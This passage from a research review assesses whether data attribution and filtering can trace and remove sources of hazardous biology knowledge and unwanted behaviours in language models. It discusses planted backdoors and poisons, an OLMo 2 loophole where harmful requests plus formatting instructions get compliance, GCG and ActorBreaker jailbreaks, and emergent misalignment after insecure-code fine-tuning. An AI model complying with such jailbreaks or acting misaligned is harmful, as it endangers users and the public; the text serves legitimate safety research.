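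The table partly supports them. When pretraining data was strictly filtered, switching from the strict annealing filter to the mild one cut the number of deleted annealing documents by about half, but raised the average of the two WMDP scores by only half a point. The model evidently would have learned nothing relevant from many of the deleted documents. Random samples of the deletions included an article about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopaedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament.

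Most of the documents deleted from the annealing data were academic papers or web pages. This is only weak evidence that specialist papers are the main source of hazardous knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from specialist papers. It would therefore flag papers more readily than a forum thread that gave the same information in everyday words. The researchers point out this bias, and to reduce it they added versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles to the classifier's training data.

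Even a small share of a pretraining corpus is a very large number of documents. The strict filter deleted about 34.5 million in pretraining alone. If nine in ten of those were irrelevant, almost 3.5 million would still be relevant. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much narrower filter, which deleted only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, but they didn't include it in their main tests. That model's WMDP score would help show how concentrated the knowledge is.

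The filtered models' slow recovery is some evidence that the sources are spread out. The forget set includes papers on which WMDP questions were based. If a few specialist papers were enough to teach each fact, two passes through them should have restored the knowledge quickly. But the slow recovery could also be due to the fine-tuning learning rate, which was 15 times lower than the one at the start of pretraining, so each paper changed the model less. A model that has read almost no virology may also be unable to learn much from an advanced paper on it.

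Knowledge can be spread within documents too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them ignorant of medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They compared deleting whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens from every document. They calculated that, for the largest models, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and more than 7,000 times less to match the token-filtered model.

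Part of that gap could be due to how much each filter removed, because Rathi and Radford set the two classifiers' thresholds separately. In another experiment, with 521-million-parameter models, they removed varying shares of all tokens, from 3 to 50 per cent. Token filtering worsened the prediction of medical text as much as document filtering did, but worsened the prediction of biology text less. They conclude that models learn from short stretches of text inside documents about something else. They give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional French phrases on English pages.

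An important source may therefore be two sentences in a long article about a politician's illness. An attribution method that gives each document one averaged score would probably rank the article low because of what Yu and colleagues call dilution. A topic filter that judges whole documents would probably not remove it.

The two sets of experiments are consistent if hazardous knowledge is concentrated in certain subjects but spread across many documents. Most of it is in text about a recognisable topic, which is why crude filters work. But that text spans millions of documents, some of which are mainly about other topics.

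### Facts and procedures

WMDP mostly tests facts. Someone troubleshooting a laboratory procedure also has to reason from what they know, and a model's ability to do this may come from a different kind of text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the sources of both factual knowledge and reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each of 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data influenced each model's own answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

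A search of the 500 most influential documents for each query found the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. It almost never found the answer to a maths problem, even when the answer appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for maths problems often showed how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or computer code. A document that influenced one slope problem usually influenced the others to a similar degree, whereas the influential documents were mostly different for each factual question.

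Single documents also had less influence on the maths answers. Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the amount of information in the answer, to make long and short answers comparable, and the scores for maths were usually much lower. They infer that the models draw on a broad range of documents when they reason and depend little on any one.

Planted facts resemble the factual questions in this experiment, because a few documents contain the answer and a method succeeds by finding them. If troubleshooting works more like the maths problems, the influential text won't contain the answer, and neither keyword search nor an answer key based on which documents support the answer would identify it. Some of that text might be ordinary laboratory manuals, which a developer wouldn't want to delete even if a method correctly ranked them first.

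That step from school maths to laboratory work is a guess, and the maths results are also estimates, because nobody pretrained either model again without the top-ranked documents. Ruis and colleagues did check EK-FAC on smaller fine-tuning tasks, where deleting the examples it ranked highest and retraining reduced accuracy more than deleting random examples or those chosen by gradient similarity. The difference between 55 and 30 per cent is also weak evidence about model size, since only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models. By design, each model had answered half of its factual questions wrongly, which probably lowered both figures.

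### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose that each of $n$ documents would teach a model a certain fact with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The model fails to learn the fact only if all of them fail to teach it, so it knows the fact with probability

$$P(n)=1-0.5^{\,n}.$$

If $n=1$, removing the document reduces the probability that the model learns the fact from 0.5 to zero. If $n=20$, removing one document reduces that probability by $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, and removing ten still leaves it at 0.999.

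Each of the 20 documents therefore has an influence of about one millionth. Gradient-based methods estimate the influence of a set by adding these up, which gives 20 millionths. But removing all 20 would reduce the probability from almost 1 to zero, so the sum is too small by a factor of about 50,000.

The ranking can still be right, because it only requires these 20 documents to score higher than the rest. Yu and colleagues' repaired methods did this with 50 documents per invented function. But an auditor who deletes the top ten and retrains will see almost no change, and may conclude that a perfect ranking was wrong. The auditor has to delete 19 of the 20 to bring the probability down to 0.5. A simple backdoor is easier to disable, because it seems to need a minimum number of poisons to work.

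A probability of 0.5 is high for a specialised fact that appears once in a long document. If a model learns the fact from each of $n$ documents with probability $p$, the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^n$, and the results depend heavily on $p$.

| Chance that one document teaches the fact | Documents | Probability that the model knows the fact | Reduction from deleting one | Probability after deleting half | Probability after deleting 90% |
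|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 100 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Redundancy is the biggest problem for the facts a model has learned best. If each document containing a fact has a strong effect on the model, an audit is useless unless it finds nearly all of them. An incomplete audit is still worthwhile when the effects are weak, because each deletion helps a little.

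The WMDP scores give a rough idea of where hazardous facts lie on this scale. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had a cloze score of 36.3 per cent. If a model answers correctly whenever it knows the fact and guesses among four options otherwise, that score implies that it knew about 15 per cent of the answers. Its multiple-choice score implies about 24 per cent. Most of the hazardous facts were apparently in the lower half of the table, where even an imperfect filter helps a lot, though an average can't rule out that the model knew a few facts very well and the rest not at all. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which trained on far more text, scored 64.6 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions, which implies that it knew more than half. Deleting the same share of documents from its training data might have had less effect.

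Not all results on scale support that worry. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as they trained larger models on more text, even though their classifiers must have missed some medical text at every size. They haven't tested this above 1.8 billion parameters. But *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites experiments in which filtering failed when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. It describes an alternative that confines the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training, so developers can remove those parameters afterwards. Knowledge from unlabelled harmful examples tends to end up in the same parameters, so the labelling doesn't have to be complete.

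Filters accept unnecessary deletions in order to miss few relevant documents, and attribution methods make the opposite compromise. On a labelled test set made up mostly of biology papers and their rewritten versions, the term list of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. Because the same knowledge appears in many documents, missing relevant ones does far more harm than deleting irrelevant ones. Attribution could reduce the number of deletions, but this is an advantage only if its rankings are very complete.

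### Teaching a filtered model again

Quirke and colleagues ran the most direct test of attribution on hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned the strictly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85 per cent from the WMDP forget set and 15 per cent from the annealing data. They then used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the model's performance on WMDP's biology questions.

To check the scores, they deleted the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and trained the filtered model again on the rest. Its loss on the questions was 0.062 higher than with all the tokens, compared with 0.003 higher when they deleted 10 per cent at random. Deleting the tokens MAGIC scored highest therefore raised the loss about 20 times as much, which is good evidence that MAGIC can identify influential text in real scientific papers that nobody wrote as a test.

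This setting is still much closer to a planted test than to pretraining. The filter had already removed most other sources of the knowledge, so Quirke and colleagues knew in advance that almost everything relevant was in their fine-tuning set. That set was also mainly papers on the relevant subject, including some that the questions came from. In pretraining, a method would have to find such papers among hundreds of millions of documents, and the model could have learned the same facts elsewhere.

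The experiment compared MAGIC with random deletion but not with a keyword baseline. Random deletion is a weak baseline because it removes headings, references and filler as often as it removes facts. Deleting the passages that BM25 ranked highest for the WMDP questions would have shown whether MAGIC's compute-heavy calculation found anything that keyword matching would miss. Quirke and colleagues report that Jaburi and colleagues (2025) did compare attribution with a text-only tool, WildGuard, when they traced a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour, and that filtering by attribution worked at least as well.

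A rise of 0.062 in the loss is also hard to interpret. If the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, the typical probability fell by about 6 per cent, for example from 0.40 to 0.376. The paper doesn't report how far fine-tuning had lowered the loss, so it is unclear whether this is a large change. Fine-tuning may not have lowered it much, because O'Brien and colleagues had found that the filtered models resist fine-tuning on more than twice as many tokens from the same collection. The same questions also seem to have been used both to choose the tokens and to measure the effect, so it is unclear how far the damage would extend to other questions on the subject.

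WMDP is an imperfect measure of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by training them on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. Further fine-tuning on these documents often raised the WMDP score instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the model exploit patterns in the questions. Even a perfect attribution method could therefore give a high score to text that contains no correct hazardous information, because the text improves performance on the test.

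### Accuracy on ordinary text

Quirke and colleagues also measured accuracy on text unrelated to hazards. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and calculated each method's linear datamodeling score, which is the correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. The table gives the average score over 50 held-out passages.

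| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

This text contains no planted examples, so MAGIC's score shows that attribution can be very accurate on natural data. Adding up the effects of single examples also worked well here. This is consistent with the redundancy arithmetic, because a random subset of the training data will usually keep some of the documents that teach a common fact. An auditor tries to remove all of those documents, and then the sum can be badly wrong.

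The methods that researchers have run on pretraining data have low scores. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC, and Chang and colleagues used TrackStar on all of C4. Quirke and colleagues consider TrackStar's low score consistent with its compression of gradients. They tested MAGIC only on fine-tuning. To trace a natural hazardous capability, a developer would want a method that is as accurate as MAGIC and works at TrackStar's scale.

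These scores don't directly show how well a method finds sources. A method with a correlation of 0.26 over random subsets can still produce a useful list of the most influential documents, and EK-FAC's choices did more damage than random ones in the fine-tuning check by Ruis and colleagues. But with a correlation that low, EK-FAC's estimates explain only a small part of the variation between retrained models, even for a small model and a modest training set.

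### Choosing data for general capabilities

Developers can also test a ranking by adding data. If a method correctly identifies which documents teach a capability, training on the documents it ranks highest should strengthen that capability. Jiao and colleagues tried this with a 1-billion-parameter model after 10,000 and after 30,000 steps of pretraining. Each method ranked web documents against examples from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers then trained the model for 200 more steps on about 100,000 of the selected documents and gave it seven tests of science knowledge, common sense and reading.

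The table gives the average score on the seven tests. The compute column shows total compute relative to random selection. MATES trains a small model to predict influence with little compute, and the educational-value classifier uses only the text.

| Method | Average after 10,000 steps | Average after 30,000 steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
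| Grad-Cos | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

BM25 and Grad-Cos score almost the same at both points, although Grad-Cos takes 11 times as much computation. All the methods beat random selection, but by about one point at most. Jiao and colleagues suggest that methods that use the model may gain more in a long training run, because their selections can change as the model learns, while BM25's cannot. A 200-step experiment is too short to show this.

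Their fine-tuning results are less favourable to gradients. They selected instructions to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, aiming to improve its performance on one test at a time, and compared the results with the average of three random selections.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) | BBH (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, average | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
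| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Representation similarity, weighted version | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Grad-Cos and LESS scored below the random average on all three tests. Some of these gaps are within the noise, since the three random selections ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 on MMLU. Both methods had done well at finding swapped facts with the smaller models, but that success didn't carry over to choosing data for these natural capabilities.

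General capabilities may be unusually hard for any document ranking. A model can learn something about reading or common sense from almost any well-written text, so the best 100,000 documents can't be much better than a random 100,000. Hazardous biology is in a narrower part of the corpus, so a good ranking should beat random selection by more there, but a topic filter would also find much of that material.

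## Tracing unwanted behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers have also tried to trace behaviours that nobody planted, such as complying with harmful requests or producing insults. These are dispositions rather than hazardous knowledge. A model that complies with a request for a dangerous protocol must already have learned the protocol, and deleting the text from which it learned to comply would leave that knowledge in place. The cases are still useful evidence because their causes are natural and retraining is often feasible. Many dispositions come from post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant and uses far less text than pretraining.

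### A loophole in OLMo 2

AllenAI publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 2 models. After ordinary fine-tuning, it trained the models on 378,341 preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each pair has an accepted and a rejected response to the same prompt, and DPO makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. AllenAI sampled the responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. It then accepted the highest-scoring response and rejected one chosen at random from the rest.

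Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to comply with harmful requests followed by a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". It complied with these requests 7.6 per cent of the time, but still refused harmful requests on their own. Before DPO it had almost never complied with either kind. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the compliance rate with the added instruction was 25 per cent.

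They traced the loophole by comparing activations instead of gradients. Suppose the model answers prompt $p$ with $r_0$ before DPO and with $r_1$ afterwards. Let $\bar a(p,r)$ be the average activation at one layer, over the tokens of response $r$, when the pre-DPO model reads $p$ followed by $r$. The change in behaviour and the training pair $d$, with accepted response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, then each become a difference between two such averages:

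$$v=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\qquad v_d=\bar a(p_d,r_d^{+})-\bar a(p_d,r_d^{-}).$$

The pair's score is the cosine between $v_d$ and $v$. Each difference compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's subject should largely cancel out. Suppose activations had only two components, compliance and length, and $v$ is (0.8, 0.2). If a pair's accepted response complies and its rejected response refuses, the difference might be (0.7, 0.1), which gives a cosine of 0.99. If the accepted response is only longer, the difference might be (0, 0.5), which gives 0.24.

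Xiao and Aranguri had first found the loophole using the same vectors. They computed the cosines between random user prompts and random training pairs, grouped the similar ones and read the groups. One group contained harmful prompts with detailed instructions, along with pairs in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. Evidently GPT-4o had sometimes graded a compliant response above a refusal. Other groups showed the model learning to use bold type and to give longer answers to greetings.

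To attribute the behaviour, they averaged $v$ over 150 artificial prompts that triggered the loophole. They compared the ranking with one from LESS, adapted to preference pairs, and one from a language model judge that scored how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. They then either deleted the top-ranked pairs or switched their labels, so that the refusal became the accepted response, and ran DPO again. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 120 prompts from real users, with 100 responses to each. The percentage was 7.6 with the data unchanged.

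| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Activation difference | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Language model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs that the activation method ranked highest cut the behaviour by about 63 per cent, and switching their labels cut it by 78 per cent. Switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs also cut it by about a third, so part of the 78 per cent reduction is not specific to the top-ranked pairs.

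Xiao and Aranguri write that their activation method outperforms LESS and the judge, but this holds only for the largest changes. With 3,000 deletions, LESS and the judge each removed about half of the behaviour, while the activation method removed only a third. With 30,000 deletions, it leads the judge by 0.75 percentage points, but the three random deletions differ by up to 1.5. The published margins of error reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs, so the lead may be noise. The method is much cheaper, at an estimated $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

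They chose this behaviour partly because it has "no simple lexical signal", unlike bold type, which is easy to count. The behaviour does lack such a signal, but the pairs responsible for it turned out to be easy to describe. The judge read only the text and was not told to look for formatting requests, yet its first 3,000 deletions removed 54 per cent of the behaviour. Many of the rejected responses may contain stock refusals such as "I can't assist with that". If so, a plain text search for those phrases could have found many of the same pairs, but the experiment did not include that baseline.

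### Behaviours that survived filtering

*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports much weaker results for a longer list of behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users "your feelings are valid". Its methods included language model judges, probes, other activation-based methods and EK-FAC. For most behaviours, no method did better than deleting data at random, although the methods had first been checked on planted examples.

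Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents contained "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Deleting the 10 per cent of documents that the methods ranked highest did not reduce how often the model said "your feelings are valid". The model may have learned in pretraining to reassure people, or it may have learned this from many fine-tuning conversations that express sympathy in other words.

Both studies examined bold type. Xiao and Aranguri measured a rise from about 1.1 to 6.1 bold markers per response after DPO and found training pairs that matched the change, but they tested only the loophole by retraining. Mislabelled responses to harmful requests are probably a small and distinct part of the preference data, whereas answers with bold headings may be spread throughout it. If so, deleting 8 per cent of the pairs could remove most of what causes the loophole but very little of what causes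 the formatting.

Toxic language seems to lie between these cases. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, pretrained Pythia-160M, a small model, on a billion tokens of ordinary web text. They used EK-FAC to score every training example by its influence on toxic completions, deleted the highest-scoring examples and pretrained again. Deleting up to 10 per cent of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 per cent but raised perplexity by 21 per cent.

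Much simpler filters worked better. Coalson and colleagues measured each prompt's worst toxicity score over 25 completions. The average across prompts was 0.557 for the unfiltered model, 0.413 after deleting every text with a word from a banned list, and 0.339 after deleting every text that a toxicity classifier flagged. The comparison somewhat favours the filters, because Coalson and colleagues replaced the filtered texts with clean ones and used the same classifier to choose the deletions and score the final models. But the word list used neither the classifier nor any information about the model, and it still reduced toxicity by 26 per cent.

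Coalson and colleagues blame the benign words in each document, much as Yu and colleagues blame dilution. Their own method, IF-Guide, scores each token separately and subtracts its influence on non-toxic completions. It selects at most 2 per cent of the tokens, with a preference for documents that contain many high-scoring ones. Deleting these tokens isn't enough, they say, because the model can still learn from the toxic text that remains. They therefore train the model to avoid them. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, the new loss is

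$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\ln p_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\ln p_j.$$

The first sum is the usual training loss. The second rewards the model for giving the selected tokens a low probability, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of that reward. With $\lambda$ set to 1, worst-case toxicity fell to 0.101 and perplexity rose slightly, from 25.8 to 26.8.

This is a good way to make a model less toxic, but it is a poor test of attribution because training a model not to say certain words will stop it from saying them regardless of where it learned them. The main comparison doesn't include the same penalty on banned words, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on influence scores.

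### Filtering a million instructions

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to find harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety. They used Tulu 3, a popular post-training set of 939,343 examples covering mathematics, code and conversation. All six authors list an affiliation with DatologyAI, a data-curation company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filtering works.

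Their method, SimpleLoRIF, makes gradients small enough to store for every example. It first compresses each layer's gradient to a matrix of 32 by 32 numbers by random projection. It then approximates that matrix by the product of two vectors, $uv^{\top}$, which takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. The dot product of two such matrices needs only the vectors:

$$\langle u_1v_1^{\top},\,u_2v_2^{\top}\rangle=(u_1\cdot u_2)(v_1\cdot v_2).$$

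SimpleLoRIF omits the Hessian and uses only the last four blocks of layers. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, processing all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

Reddy and colleagues ranked the examples by their gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset and deleted the top 20 per cent. They named the remainder SafeTulu and fine-tuned several models on it, three times each. To test safety, they used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table gives GCG's success rate in per cent. For comparison, it includes results for an earlier gradient filter by He and colleagues (2024) and for a judge, Qwen 3 8B, that rated the safety of each example's text. Each filter deleted 20 per cent of the data.

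| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random deletion | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Language model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Filter by He and colleagues | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of up to 22 per cent, which is Qwen's relative fall from 47.7 to 37.0. SafeTulu also did best, by smaller margins, against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to the harmful request through several harmless-looking questions. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and code changed little. The improvement appeared in all four models over repeated runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

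The comparison with the judge is less convincing. On Llama 3.2 1B, Reddy and colleagues varied the share of examples that each filter deleted. With 5 per cent deleted, the attack succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time after the judge's filtering and 35.0 per cent after the gradient filtering, a difference within the margin of error. The large gap appeared only with 20 per cent deleted, when the judge's filtering had stopped helping.

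By then the judge was probably deleting examples almost at random. It scored each one from 0 to 5 in whole numbers, and a random draw decided which tied examples to delete. It removed between 15.4 and 15.7 per cent of nearly every harmless subset, from algebra to questions about tables, as one would expect if it scored nearly all of them 0 and the draw chose which to delete. If $f$ is the share of all examples with a score above 0, then $f+0.155(1-f)=0.20$, so $f$ is about 5 per cent. The rubric concerned suitability for a general audience and penalised things like mild profanity and medical advice without a disclaimer, so a judge told to look for text that might weaken refusals could do better or worse.

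The deleted examples also have no clear common feature. In one set of maths problems, examples with a Python error message were 1.7 times as likely to be deleted as the average example. Simple programming tasks and stories that involve arithmetic were also more likely to be deleted. Reddy and colleagues propose that direct answers may teach a general habit of compliance, but stress that these patterns are only suggestive. SafeTulu also lacks about 40 per cent of the examples from two subsets about harmful requests, including plain refusals. Refusals presumably help keep a model safe, so the filter may have removed some useful data along with the damaging data.

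### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is an intermediate case. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, as when a model trained on insecure code starts giving malicious advice about everyday life. The experimenter chooses the fine-tuning data, but nobody writes the broader behaviour into it.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients link a model's harmful answers to the insecure code it trained on. They collected harmful answers to non-programming questions from a Qwen model and a Mistral model that had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then measured how similar the gradients of those answers were to the gradients of the insecure examples and of 6,000 matching secure ones. The AUC, here the probability that a random insecure example scores higher on similarity than a random secure one, was 0.604 for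 Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance. Before the models trained on insecure code, it was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral.

This shows that the two kinds of example differ in gradient space, but not that the similarity measures influence. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which could make the examples' gradients differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Comparing the examples with the fine-tuned models' harmless answers would help rule this out, but Reddy and colleagues don't report that comparison. When they used the fine-tuned Qwen model to score Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the secure examples usually scored higher. They didn't retrain any model in this experiment.

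The comparison of attribution with WildGuard that Quirke and colleagues describe did involve retraining. Jaburi and colleagues reported it in 2025, in a paper that *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists as a withdrawn conference submission. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), appears to be its successor and is much more thorough. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, then asked it 44 unrelated questions and had another language model score the answers. They retrained the model 12 times for each filter, with different random seeds, which makes their results unusually reliable.

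They built the query from the model's own answers, not from samples of the training data. They generated ten answers to each question and subtracted the question's average score from each answer's score, so better and worse answers counted in opposite directions. This cancels out whatever the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice. A query built from only half of the questions gave similar results on the full set, so the method wasn't simply fitting the test questions.

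After training on all the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Deleting a random 20 per cent of the examples made almost no difference. Deleting the 20 per cent that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and deleting the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. Deleting the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful didn't significantly change the rate.

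WildGuard was at a disadvantage because every example was bad advice, so Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on an even mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard distinguished the two better than EK-FAC did, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171. Yet filtering by EK-FAC's scores worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard's. In DATE-LM's test with planted unsafe conversations, too, the method that detected bad examples more accurately was no better for choosing which examples to delete.

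The most influential examples for one model were often not the most influential for another. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes correlated negatively for the other subjects. Deleting examples chosen by OLMo's own scores usually changed OLMo's behaviour more than deleting examples chosen by another model's scores. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about the particular model that reading the text could not provide. By contrast, scores from small models worked well on other models in SafeTulu and IF-Guide, which suggests that those methods rely more on properties of the text that affect most models in the same way.

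Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what made some advice more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples for such qualities changed the model less than selecting them with EK-FAC.

*Concept Influence* also found that a small part of the data can have a large effect. A model fine-tuned on a full set of insecure code scored only about 1 per cent for "evil" behaviour, but one trained on just the most influential examples scored roughly ten times as high. Simple filters based on activation vectors sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely when the fine-tuning data was far removed from the behaviour, as with the school maths problems in GSM8K.

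Fine-tuning may only bring out what the model learned earlier. Other researchers have found internal features that resemble a harmful character and help control emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues cite Vetter and colleagues (2026), *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, who traced these features to pretraining documents. They found that text written as artificial instructions and responses, or in a language model's typical phrasing, seems important for turning the features into misaligned behaviour. If they are right, ranking the fine-tuning data alone can reveal only part of the cause.

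### What retraining proves

Deleting a set of training data and retraining the model can show that the set mattered. In OLMo 2, the best deletions lowered the rate of the unwanted behaviour to about 3 per cent, while no random deletion brought it below 6.7 per cent.

The same results show that the methods didn't find every responsible pair. The model almost never complied before DPO, so the 2.9 per cent compliance that remained after the best deletion must depend on pairs still in the data. Even zero compliance wouldn't prove that a deletion was complete, since the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 poisons still in the data.

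A successful deletion also does not show that every deleted example mattered. The judge's first 3,000 deletions in OLMo 2 brought the rate down to 3.5 per cent. After 30,000, the rate was 3.6 per cent, so the other 27,000 made no measurable difference as a group.

Two very different deletions can also reduce a behaviour by similar amounts. Xiao and Aranguri noticed that some of the 20 language models behind the preference data had written more than their share of the top-ranked responses. These were two InternLM and two Gemma models in the activation method's ranking, and four others, from the Yi, Tulu, Mistral and MPT families, in the judge's. Deleting every pair with a response from the activation method's four models reduced the behaviour by 69 per cent, and doing the same for the judge's four reduced it by 60 per cent.

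Those shares add up to 129 per cent, so they can't be separate portions of one total. Some pairs contain a response from each group, so both deletions removed them. The behaviour may also need a certain amount of mislabelled data, in which case removing enough from any source would weaken it. A variant of the activation method achieved the largest reduction, 85 per cent, but the four models it identified had written nearly a quarter of all the accepted responses. No control run deleted the data from four randomly chosen models.

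Deleting important examples can have little effect if the remaining ones are enough to produce the behaviour. In the experiments with bad career advice, deleting the most influential fifth lowered the rate by only five percentage points. But a random 5 per cent of the advice made the model as misaligned as the full set did, so the remaining four fifths were far more than enough. The differences were much larger when the model was trained only on selected examples. The most influential 5 per cent produced a rate of up to 60 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the least influential 5 per cent.

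Training on a set alone also has a weakness, because an example might matter a great deal on its own and very little in the full mixture, or the reverse. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, argue that the effect of harmful examples depends on the structure of the rest of the dataset and on how difficult the tasks are for the model.

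Using both tests would help distinguish a wrong ranking from redundancy in a case such as "your feelings are valid". If a model trained only on the top-ranked 10 per cent used the phrase much more than one trained on a random 10 per cent, redundancy would be the more likely reason that deletion had no effect.

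## Whether results on planted cases carry over to natural ones

A developer who trusts a method on natural hazardous capabilities because it found planted poisons is relying on a three-step argument:

1. The method finds the training examples that caused a planted behaviour.
2. Planted and natural causes are alike in whatever the method uses to find them.
3. Therefore the method will find the training examples behind a natural capability.

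Even the first step needs more than a good score against an answer key. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) describes a small model for tabular data, pretrained on 5,000 synthetic tasks whose origins were recorded. The experimenters knew how each task was generated but not whether the model had learned a particular behaviour from it, so they also removed tasks and retrained the model. In DATE-LM, the 70 unsafe JailbreakBench examples raised the share of worst-grade answers by only four percentage points, so a method that found all 70 would have identified the cause of only that small increase.

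The "TY" backdoor is a stronger case, because the insult never appeared without the poisons and RepT found nearly all of them. Whether RepT would also find natural causes depends on how similar they are to planted ones.

### Wording, concentration and unusual behaviour

Planted text usually contains something easy to match, such as an invented name, a trigger or the style of a single dataset. Hazardous biology text also has easily matched wording, and the term list of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in their test set. But technical terms mainly separate biology from other subjects, and an attribution method also has to rank documents within biology. BM25 gives little weight to a word that most documents contain, so searching virology papers for "virus" does little to identify which ones the model learned from. The similarity in wording gives reason to expect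 that a method will find the right subject, but a topic filter can do that too.

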